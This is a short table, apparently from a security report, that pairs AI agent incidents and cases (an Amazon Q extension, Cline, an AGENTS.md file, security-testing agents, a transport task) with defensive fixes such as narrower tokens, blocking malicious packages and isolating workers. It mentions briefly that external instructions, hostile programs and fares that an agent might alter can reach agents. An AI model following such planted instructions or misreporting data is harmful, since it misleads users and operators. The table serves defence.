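| Amazon Q extension | Give the build system's GitHub token only the access it needs | Documented; AWS blamed the token's excessive access |
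| AIR's landing-page skill | Refuse setup instructions from outside pages that can change after review | Inferred |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Block known malicious packages at installation | Documented; Forever Security stopped the installation |
| Cline | Accept new versions only from the project's build workflow, not from anyone with a token | Inferred; Cline has since made this change |
| Security-testing agents | Isolate the worker from secrets and the operator's computer; the agent would still run the hostile program | Inferred from the researchers' proposed design |
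| HAT-Lab's transport task | Show fares from a source the agent and the ride company's tool can't alter | Inferred |
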